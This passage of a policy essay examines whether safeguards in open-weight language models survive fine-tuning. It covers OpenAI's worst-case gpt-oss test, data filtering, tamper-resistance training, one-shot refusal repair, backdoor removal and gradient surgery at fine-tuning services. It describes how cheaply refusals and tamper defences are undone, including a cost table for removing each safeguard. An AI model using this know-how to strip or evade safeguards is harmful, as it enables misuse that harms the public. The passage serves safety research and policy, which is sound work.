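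The results support Hacker and Holweg's scan for risks by modifiers, but their default of treating light fine-tuning as minor now looks too lenient. Fine-tuning on general or programming instructions weakened refusals by 10 points or more in 54 of the 63 LoRA runs on the seven main models that Cao and colleagues tested. Hacker and Holweg's exception for unexpected harmful behaviour would cover these cases only if the modifier looked for such behaviour. After three years of published results, a company that fine-tunes a chatbot on general instructions and never tests its refusals should not be able to avoid Williams and colleagues' conditions by claiming ignorance.

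For deployment oversight, a weakened refusal matters more in some products than in others. If hospital staff can only press a button that drafts a discharge letter, few of them will send the model a harmful request. If the firm puts the same weights behind a public chatbot, many people will, so the firm should test the refusals and add a filter outside the model, where fine-tuning can't weaken it. These steps don't help when someone runs a model with its safeguards removed alone at home. Protection then depends on what the model can do and on the physical controls Howard wants.

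## Whether cheap fine-tuning adds dangerous abilities

A model without refusals can still only help with things it is able to do. If cheap fine-tuning merely uncovers abilities from pre-training, a tester could remove the refusals before release, get the best performance possible out of the model, and treat the result as a rough upper limit on what later modifiers will get. If cheap fine-tuning can also add substantial new abilities, that limit won't hold, because the tester can't fine-tune the model on data that doesn't exist yet.

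*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training. But it can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability or adds one. Teaching a model to lay out a discharge letter mostly uncovers ability, since the model could already write. Training it on a trillion tokens of a language it barely knew adds ability. Teaching it to use a web browser is somewhere in between, because the model hasn't learned any biology, for example, but can now look it up.

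### Compute-equivalent gain

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, argued early on that people could add capabilities to a downloaded model without paying for pre-training. They didn't measure how much. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to, using a figure they called the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which the original training compute would have to grow to match the improvement a technique gives. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach the same score, then

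compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" examined fourteen techniques for improving trained models, using other researchers' published results. Most improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. On many tests, asking a model to think step by step helped more than a ninefold increase would. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, and some techniques needed no training.

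Suppose a technique improves the 70-billion-parameter model from the cost example on some test as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. The model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so on that test it would now perform like a model trained with 3.15 × 10^25 FLOP. If the technique took 1 per cent of the original compute, the modifier would have used 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, bringing the total to about 6.4 × 10^24. The fine-tuned model would therefore still be under the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's framework, while a model actually trained with 3.15 × 10^25 FLOP would be well over it.

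Most of these techniques improve a model at only a few things, whereas more pre-training improves it at nearly everything. That makes the gain less alarming. One technique taught a 6.7-billion-parameter model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The model then beat GPT-3, which had taken about twenty times as much compute, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. The calculator made the model better at arithmetic but wouldn't help with other tasks, such as writing a letter.

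The figures also depend heavily on the test. Fine-tuning on a large, carefully cleaned collection of scientific papers gave a gain of more than 67 on two hard tests of mathematics and science, but only about 5 on two easier ones. It was also one of the more compute-intensive techniques, using about 10 per cent of the original compute. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, showed a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many standard language tests. The gain was so large because GPT-3 already had much of the ability but often didn't use it on request, and making the model bigger did little to fix that. It doesn't mean that InstructGPT was as good overall as a model trained with 3,900 times the compute.

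Davidson and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They had to compare some models from different families, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique looks good. Combining techniques probably brings diminishing returns. They have little confidence in any single figure but think the figures are informative together, which seems fair. But even a narrow gain is a safety concern if it is in a dangerous field.

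### Reasoning training and distillation

Techniques of this kind have become more important since 2023. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that AI improvements increasingly come from what developers do after initial training. The biggest change has been reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through a problem before it answers.

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated how much reasoning training improves a model. On a set of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did about as well as its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, would have done with nine times as much pre-training compute. Across several pairs of models, the central estimate of this gain was about tenfold, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold. The reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent to the training compute.

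Some of that gain comes from letting the model write more before it answers, which costs money every time someone uses it. For Anthropic's Claude models, Epoch AI found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If the combined gain is tenfold, training alone accounts for a factor of about three. The gains were largest in fields like mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, but the gains still covered a much broader range of tasks than a calculator does.

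Calling this cheap fine-tuning is a stretch, however. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 20 per cent of the pre-training bill would be about $2.4 million. That may seem cheap to a company that has just spent $12 million on pre-training, but not to a hobbyist. Developers also now tend to do this training themselves before they release a model, so a modifier gains less by repeating it.

Distillation adds ability more cheaply, because the training material comes from a better model. Davidson and colleagues looked at Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This extra training took about 2.5 per cent of the model's original training compute, and Orca then roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests. Davidson and colleagues put the gain at about tenfold, but they had to guess ChatGPT's training compute, and their guesses gave a range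 of fourfold to 24-fold. Chan and colleagues note a dispute about whether such training makes a small model more accurate or only makes its answers look better.

Distillation needs a better teacher, so it can't improve the best model in the world. But it can move some of a closed model's ability into an open one, where the closed model's filters no longer apply. That is one reason Amodei wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. If the teacher is open-weight, a malicious person would usually do better to use it directly, unless it is too large for their hardware.

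### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the most direct test of the question before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Other developers had usually reported only how often their released models refused harmful requests.

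The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to a worrying level and they thought fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

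They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. This attacker is far richer than the person with the $29 job. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost about $5.8 million at the lowest rental rate given earlier. A seven-figure budget for modifying the model would therefore be at least a sixth of the cost of training it.

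The researchers wanted to find out whether the model could reach "High" capability under OpenAI's safety policy. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They used four biology tests of their own, most of them harmless stand-ins for steps where an attacker might need help.

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
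| Long written answers about creating biological threats | about 20% | Above the experts | Worse |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for experts in consensus | Between the two | One point better |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts | Worse |
| Fixing errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts | Worse |

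The comparison with o3, a closed OpenAI model, mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests and found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average.

To see how much the release would add to what people could already download, the researchers also compared the fine-tuned model with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but often only slightly. It was clearly better only at fixing errors in unpublished procedures, and in SecureBio's tests it beat DeepSeek by about 3 to 5 points. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned the Chinese models, so the real gap was probably smaller.

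The extra training added very little cybersecurity ability. The fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking challenges, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was small enough to be due to chance. Without hints, neither of these models nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, none of which added more than 4 points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. Someone searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

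OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in either field, and the company released the model. It had more than 3 million downloads a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote about it.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the model's improvement in biology to removing its refusals and letting it browse the web. Specialist training also helped somewhat, but the model still fell short of experts at fixing laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built a dataset to address that weakness. In cybersecurity, the original model never refused the test questions and browsing rarely helped, so these changes revealed little extra ability. Most of its failures were general, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

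The researchers also tried distillation there, training gpt-oss on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, but it still got no better at the challenges. This is evidence that a weaker model can't easily learn a stronger one's skills in every field, though one failed attempt doesn't prove that distillation could never work on these challenges.

### How far the gpt-oss result carries over

The result depends on how hard OpenAI tried, and OpenAI wanted to release the model. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly dealt with all six of the urgent ones. Its remaining complaint was that OpenAI hadn't published its internal thresholds for High capability or shared them with METR, though OpenAI said it had set them in advance.

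That is a weakness, because the margin was thin. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all but the one on published laboratory procedures. A lot therefore depended on one kind of question. OpenAI had also begun to treat a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology shortly before it released gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues list reasons they may have underestimated the model. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps, their software tools were simple, and more pre-training on biology might have added knowledge that their method couldn't. The last reason matters most to whether fine-tuning can add abilities. For models trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* describes leaving viral sequences out of the training data as the usual precaution. *Best Practices for Biorisk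 Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning can sometimes restore the missing knowledge quickly, and that some of it may have been in the models all along. A specialist model trained on the right data can apparently gain more than gpt-oss did.

The test is also becoming outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published eleven months after gpt-oss was released, treats all three new models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the cheapest. So a new open-weight model that scored near the best closed ones could no longer pass by comparison with a model rated below High. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixtyfold a year. The estimate relies on subjective weights and concerns whole training runs, not fine-tuning. If it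 is even roughly right, the ability that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP one year takes about 10^23 the next. Someone looking for a dangerous model may then find it easier to download a new one than to improve an old one.

Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that when each release is compared with existing open models, a series of small improvements could take open models to a dangerous level without any single release looking important. A regulator should therefore care more about what a model can do than about how much it improves on existing open models.

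Wallace and colleagues hoped other developers would find their approach useful, but it doesn't seem to have become standard. Casper and colleagues still list testing a model under deliberate modification as an open technical problem. Soon after releasing its open-weight Inkling models, Thinking Machines Lab published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which promises "robust safety testing" and staged releases. "Robust safety testing" could mean anything from counting refusals to spending a million dollars on worst-case fine-tuning, so a law intended to require the latter would have to specify it. The company owns Tinker, so it has a particular reason to know what fine-tuning can do to its models.

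### What this means for developers, modifiers and deployers

The evidence on cheap fine-tuning jobs is fairly encouraging for oversight of the original developer. A tester with $1 million can spend more than 30,000 times as much as the $29 job cost. OpenAI's researchers had better tools than almost any modifier, and their fine-tuning mostly produced what the model could already do or look up. Even if fine-tuning adds some ability, a pre-release test only requires the testers to add at least as much as likely modifiers could. The test still needs Williams and colleagues' safety margin. Its result should state the budget and the date, and a regulator should be able to see the threshold.

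The evidence gives good reason to examine a few large modifiers for new dangerous abilities, but little reason to examine every small one. METR points out that OpenAI's test did not cover, for example, a biology start-up that extensively retrained a model and then released the weights. Such a company might have specialist data that the original developer never had, and it could add a dangerous ability without meaning to. Williams and colleagues' proposed conditions would cover it because it used a lot of compute or greatly improved the model's performance in a high-risk field.

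The browser result matters most for oversight of deployment. It supports Ghosh's point about the system around a model and is a good reason to test the finished product with its tools attached. But someone at home can also attach a browser, and no product regulator will see it. In 2025, even a model without refusals was worse than experts at diagnosing why a laboratory procedure had failed, which made Howard's controls on physical materials look more adequate. OpenAI's newer ratings suggest that governments shouldn't count on that weakness lasting.

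## Whether safeguards can be made to survive fine-tuning

A safeguard that cheap fine-tuning couldn't undo would settle much of the argument about whom to oversee. The original developer would build it in, testers would check it before release, and it would still work after thousands of people had modified the model. Some researchers have tried to build such safeguards by changing a model's training data, and others by training it in ways that make later changes harder. A third group accepts that fine-tuning will damage safeguards and tries to repair them afterwards.

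### Removing dangerous material before training

If a model has never read about a subject, someone modifying it has to teach it the subject rather than uncover what it already knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons.

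The filter had two stages. First, the researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, and a simple program searched the training data for those terms. About 91 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. The rest went to a small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents to tell dangerous biology from harmless text. Because the classifier was small and read less than a tenth of the documents, it used an estimated 0.83 per cent as much compute as training the model. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost about $8,000 at the lowest rental rate given earlier.

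For the main stage of pre-training, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the total. They used the classifier only in the final stage of one version, where it lowered the share discarded from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent. Discarding one document in twelve to remove a narrow subject also removes many harmless documents about biology. The filtered models did no worse on tests of unrelated abilities, but the hospital-software firm might still prefer a model trained on those documents.

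The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with harmless stand-in questions. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest of four answers scored 46 per cent. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a test in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the added test.

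They then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed, using about 305 million tokens of relevant biology text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text didn't bring back the missing knowledge either. Fine-tuning on the same text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that retrains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes dangerous material. Filtering therefore also protects against damage that an honest firm might do by accident.

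A filtered model can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer, the filtered ones did well on a 1,000-question test. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. They point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search better than novices, so a model without the relevant knowledge may also search badly, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

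O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about the subject to the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

### Why filtering did less for gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It reused filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To test whether the cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests but without the same cuts to its biology data. After both models were trained not to refuse, they also did about equally well on biology.

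This is consistent with the *Deep Ignorance* result. Halving the data still leaves a model many chances to learn the same fact, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly every document on the subject. The OpenAI comparison was also loose, because the two models differ in other ways. Wallace and colleagues suggest a hopeful reading: if halving the biology data made so little difference, a modifier may not gain much by quickly adding more. That may be true of material the model has already seen plenty of, but the comparison is little evidence about material that a thorough filter has removed.

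Moonshot tried something similar with hacking before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. K3.1 Pro starts from the pre-trained weights of its predecessor, K3, so the removal affected only the later stages of training and wasn't a full test of pre-training filtering.

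In Moonshot's in-house test, a model has to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version of K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent of the tasks, while a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5 per cent. K3 had solved 33.3 per cent. The cuts therefore removed 9.5 of the 57 points that the model had gained since K3, or about a sixth. Most of the remaining gain probably came from the model getting better at programming in general.

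The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Anthropic's model on three new networks, although neither completed the hardest one. It is the first open-weight model to reach that level in AISI's tests. Mythos 5 dates from June, when the Trump administration limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models, and six months later anyone could download a comparable model.

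Moonshot said it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do, a more modest aim than making the model harmless, and by its own count it succeeded. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. K3.1 Pro scored lower than that with the cuts and would have scored higher without them. Maier notes that nobody outside the company can check these comparisons, but he thinks other developers should also report results with and without such cuts. His recommendation seems right. Casper and colleagues complain that developers' published documents often omit how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to tell why one filter works and another doesn't.

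The type of harm explains part of the difference. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering a whole field of science out of the training data can give lasting protection, while filtering out niche topics or simple tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, does not. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because exact facts come from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove. A model doesn't need exact facts to be rude or to help with harmful requests. In some experiments, models trained without toxic text were easier to manipulate with certain prompts than models trained with it, perhaps because a model has to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it.

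Hacking requires exact knowledge, but programmers also need much of it to write secure software. A developer could probably reduce a model's hacking ability much further by removing most of the programming data from its training set, but few people would then want the model.

### Training against simulated attacks

Filtering has to happen before the model learns the material. For a model that has already learned it, researchers have tried to find weights that are hard to change in the wrong direction. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes two such methods. One of them, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), has an objective that in simplified form looks like this:

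minimise L_keep(W) + λ × average of L_harm(a(W)) over attacks a

As before, W is the weights, and a(W) is the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack a. L_harm measures how harmful the attacked model is, L_keep measures how much of its ordinary abilities the unattacked model has lost, and λ sets the balance between the two goals. TAR is meant to make the model behave well at a(W), after an attack, whereas ordinary safety training is meant to make it behave well at W.

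In each round, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights to reduce that harm. Over many rounds, this should produce weights that are hard to make harmful through such attacks. The other method, SEAM, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire.

Outside tests have been discouraging. O'Brien and colleagues did not use TAR as a comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and tests in 2024 and 2025 had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences of this type were "largely unsuccessful". The 2026 test of TAR and SEAM found that simple attacks could defeat both.

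Casper and colleagues note that the inventors of defences report better results than outside testers do. Papers introducing a defence often report that it withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best defence in outside tests withstood several hundred fine-tuning steps. Part of this gap may come from the different units, since one step can process a single example or dozens. But the outside testers also tried attacks that the inventors had not trained against. Inventors train each defence against a narrow set of attacks, and a real attacker can use others.

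Casper and colleagues suggested that such training might work better during pre-training, and some evidence now supports this. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data and interleaved ordinary training with steps that raised the model's loss on medical text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, a modifier needed more than 20 times as much medical text to undo the combination as to undo filtering alone.

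That is a large improvement, but the model was very small. The method could also hinder honest modifiers. If a developer applied it to medicine, the hospital-software firm would have as much trouble teaching the model medicine as anyone else, so developers would have to choose subjects that few honest modifiers need.

The benefit of filtering also varies more than the *Deep Ignorance* figures suggest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared several filters with unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, removing individual dangerous tokens took 13 times as much fine-tuning to undo as unlearning did. Removing whole documents, which is how O'Brien and colleagues filtered, took only 1.5 times as much. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pre-training compute,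 to recover the removed knowledge. The models that matter most are hundreds of times larger, so they may need proportionally even less.

### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, found that training on one more example can be enough to restore refusals that a modifier weakened by accident. They used an algorithm to choose a harmful question and a polite refusal from 256 candidates, then trained the damaged model on that pair ten times. The percentages below are the share of harmful requests each model failed to refuse.

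| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100 harmful examples | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 harmful examples | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Summaries of conversations | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Summaries of conversations | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
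| Qwen2.5-7B | Summaries of conversations | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Database queries | 0% | 12.4% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 needed ten examples, but only because OpenAI's service doesn't accept fewer. The repair took a minute or two of computing and lowered scores on the tasks the models had been fine-tuned for by at most 0.3 points. It also worked on models with a backdoor, even though the repair example didn't contain the trigger. With the trigger present, Llama's rate fell from 92.7 per cent to zero. That is encouraging for inspectors, who usually won't know the trigger, although other backdoors may be harder to remove.

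These results look almost too good. The usefulness tests covered database queries, maths, summaries and general knowledge, but they did not check whether the repaired model had started refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about the lethal dose of a drug.

Han and Takahashi did measure this side effect when they tested a repair that needs no training. They compared the original model's internal activity on different kinds of prompt to find a direction associated with safe behaviour, and packaged it as a small adapter. Anyone with a fine-tuned version of the same original model can load the adapter, and remove it if it causes trouble. A firm can therefore use the adapter on a fine-tuned model from Hugging Face without knowing how the model's maker trained it.

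The adapter raised the safety score of the Llama-3.2-1B derivatives by about 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points they had lost on average to fine-tuning. It made little difference to over-refusal or general ability, so it didn't restore the 9.5 points of general ability that those models had also lost. The Qwen models also became safer than their original, but with a sharper trade-off against usefulness. Averaged over safety, resistance to cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability, the adapter recovered about 55 per cent of what the Llama group had lost and 36 per cent for the Qwen group.

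Neither repair prevents someone from deliberately making the model unsafe again. Zhang and colleagues explain their result by showing that restoring refusals changes the weights in only a few directions, nearly opposite to those of harmful training. If a minute of training can restore refusals, they can be removed just as quickly. Han and Takahashi explicitly don't claim that their adapter would withstand someone who tailors an attack to it or has access to the weights, and someone who wants an unsafe model can choose not to load it.

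### Measuring protection by what it costs to undo

Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the most a developer can do is make this difficult. It is therefore more useful to ask how much computing, data and skill somebody would need to remove a safeguard, and how well the model would work afterwards, than whether the safeguard is tamper-proof.

The computing cost is the easiest to estimate. The table shows the estimated cost of each job on the 70-billion-parameter model from the cost example, at Together AI's rate of $2.90 per million tokens, excluding its minimum charge. The estimate for the ten-example job assumes 500 tokens per example and five passes through the data. The other estimates assume as much text per step as O'Brien and colleagues used. The original experiments used other models, so the figures give only a rough idea of scale.

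| Safeguard | Amount of fine-tuning | Result | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 10 examples | Most refusals gone | about $0.07 |
| Training against simulated attacks | 300 steps | Near the limit of the best methods in outside tests | about $27 |
| Thorough filtering of one field of biology | 10,000 steps | Safeguard still holding | about $885 |

Filtering does far better, but a cost of $885 won't stop a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that anybody able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand more. They are more hopeful that the cost of data will deter attackers. The collection of hazard-related datasets and tests they drew on cost over $200,000 to produce, and they estimate that gathering good material for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require real expertise. Material on actual weapons would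 probably be harder to assemble than their harmless stand-in. This is still a guess, because nobody knows how much effort it would take to build a dataset that works.

Even if restoring a model's missing knowledge is expensive, only one person has to pay for it. If someone spends $50,000 and then publishes the weights, everyone else can download the restored model for almost nothing. People already share thousands of models with their refusals removed, so someone would probably share this one too.

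Protection also depends on what else is available:

protection ≤ the cheaper of (undoing the safeguard, getting equally good help elsewhere)

Even if Moonshot had made its cuts to K3.1 Pro impossible to reverse, an attacker could still have downloaded DeepSeek's model, which scored higher on the same test. Filtering by one developer is much more effective if its competitors filter too.

Current methods therefore protect against only some people. Thorough filtering withstands accidental damage and probably a hobbyist without specialist data. It may slow down a small group with tens of thousands of dollars and some training in biology. It has not been tested against an attacker like the one in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, who had a budget of perhaps seven figures. At the lowest H100 rate, a million dollars buys about 23 times as much compute as O'Brien and colleagues needed to train one of their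 models from scratch. An attacker with that much money could afford training that is closer to new pre-training than to fine-tuning.

### Where this leaves oversight

The evidence gives regulators a reason to examine the original developer's work before pre-release testing. Filtering training data has the best record of any method here, and a developer has to do it before the model learns the material. This strengthens CFG's argument for oversight before development, at least for biology. A modest first step would be to require developers to report what they removed, how much, and how the model compares with an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering but none gave precise details.

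A developer can't filter out a model's willingness to help with harmful requests, though, and Moonshot's attempt to filter out hacking achieved little. Overseeing the developer can address some of what modifiers might do with biology, but much less of what they might do with refusals and hacking.

Quick repair weakens the objection that safety duties would overburden small firms that modify models. The hospital-software firm could test its model's refusals, run a two-minute repair and test again, including on harmless medical questions. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could do this automatically after each job. It makes sense to ask more of large modifiers with specialist data, because they are the ones who could put back what a filter took out, perhaps without knowing it had been removed.

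Filtering also gives deployers more control. If a model knows little about dangerous biology, what it can say about the subject depends partly on the documents and search tools the deployer connects to it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a closed model could give only vetted researchers access to a database of sensitive material. That wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because anyone running it can connect it to a browser.

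## Who is able to check a modified model

A law can require tests of modified models, but only someone who has the model or can watch people use it can carry them out. A fine-tuning service that runs its customers' models can test them. If a person trains downloaded weights at home, nobody else has the model or can see how it is used. Most cases fall between these two, and fine-tuning services, download sites, cloud providers and deployers each see a different part of how a model was modified and used.

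### Fine-tuning services

A service can check who the customer is, what the training data contains, how the training runs, how the finished model behaves and what people do with it. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists all of these except the customer check among current defences against harmful fine-tuning.

Checking customers' identities is hard. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time. The order concerned ordinary use, but a fine-tuning service that knows its customers only as paying accounts would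 have the same difficulty. OpenAI says that since 2 July 2026 an organisation can start a new fine-tuning job only if it has used a tuned model in the past 60 days. OpenAI therefore has some history for its remaining fine-tuning customers, but that history is little evidence of their intentions.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic scan of the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the scan finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories were responsible. The scan has no category for fraud or hacking. It might also block the hospital-software firm's legitimate data, because clinical notes routinely describe suicide attempts and stab wounds.

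OpenAI also screens training files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected clean data as unsafe without explaining why. Outsiders can't tell whether the data was clean, but a firm that doesn't know why its file failed can't correct it, and may take the file to a less careful service. Screening also lets some harmful training sets through.

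### Constraining the training itself

A service that runs the training can also limit what the model learns from the file. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called gradient surgery. The service keeps a small set of harmful requests that the tuned model should still answer as the original did. At each training step, it calculates two gradients, g_user from the customer's examples and g_safe from its own. If the two point in roughly opposite directions, a step that helps with the customer's task makes the model less safe.

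The program detects this by multiplying the gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. If the total, g_user · g_safe, is negative, it removes the part of the customer's gradient that conflicts with safety:

g′_user = g_user − [(g_user · g_safe) / |g_safe|²] g_safe

It then trains on g′_user + ρ g_safe, where ρ is the weight given to safety. If there is no conflict, it leaves g_user unchanged.

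Suppose a model had only two weights, with g_user = (3, −1) and g_safe = (0, 2). The dot product is 3 × 0 + (−1) × 2 = −2, so the gradients conflict. Since |g_safe|² is 4, the formula gives (3, −1) + ½ × (0, 2) = (3, 0). The customer's data changes the first weight as before but no longer pushes the second in the unsafe direction.

Yi and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google. They trained it on 1,000 examples, mostly from an ordinary task (classifying sentences as positive or negative), with different shares of harmful examples mixed in. They then gave it 1,000 harmful prompts and used another model to count the unsafe answers.

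| Method | Unsafe answers, 5% harmful data | Unsafe answers, 25% harmful data | Average accuracy on the ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Mixing safety examples into the data | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| Training without the safety instructions, then restoring them in use | 3.7% | 19.7% | 93.4% |
| Gradient surgery | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

Results on two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were similar. Twenty safety examples were enough for the service, because the program compares the tuned model's probabilities for every possible next token with the original's, which provides much more information than a single approved refusal. With only ten examples, this comparison kept unsafe answers to 4.6 per cent, while training on approved refusals left them at 31.5 per cent.

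This is a good result against someone who hides harmful examples in a useful dataset, but weaker evidence that the method would help an honest firm. The ordinary tasks were judging sentiment, sorting news stories and solving school maths problems. Yi and colleagues didn't test general instructions, which did the most damage in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

Gradient surgery used about 3.8 times as much GPU memory-time as plain fine-tuning. If the price rose in proportion, the $29 job would cost about $110, which most businesses could afford. A version that used only about twice as much memory-time as plain fine-tuning let through more unsafe answers. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft mentions such a constraint in describing its safety checks.

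### Testing the result and watching its use

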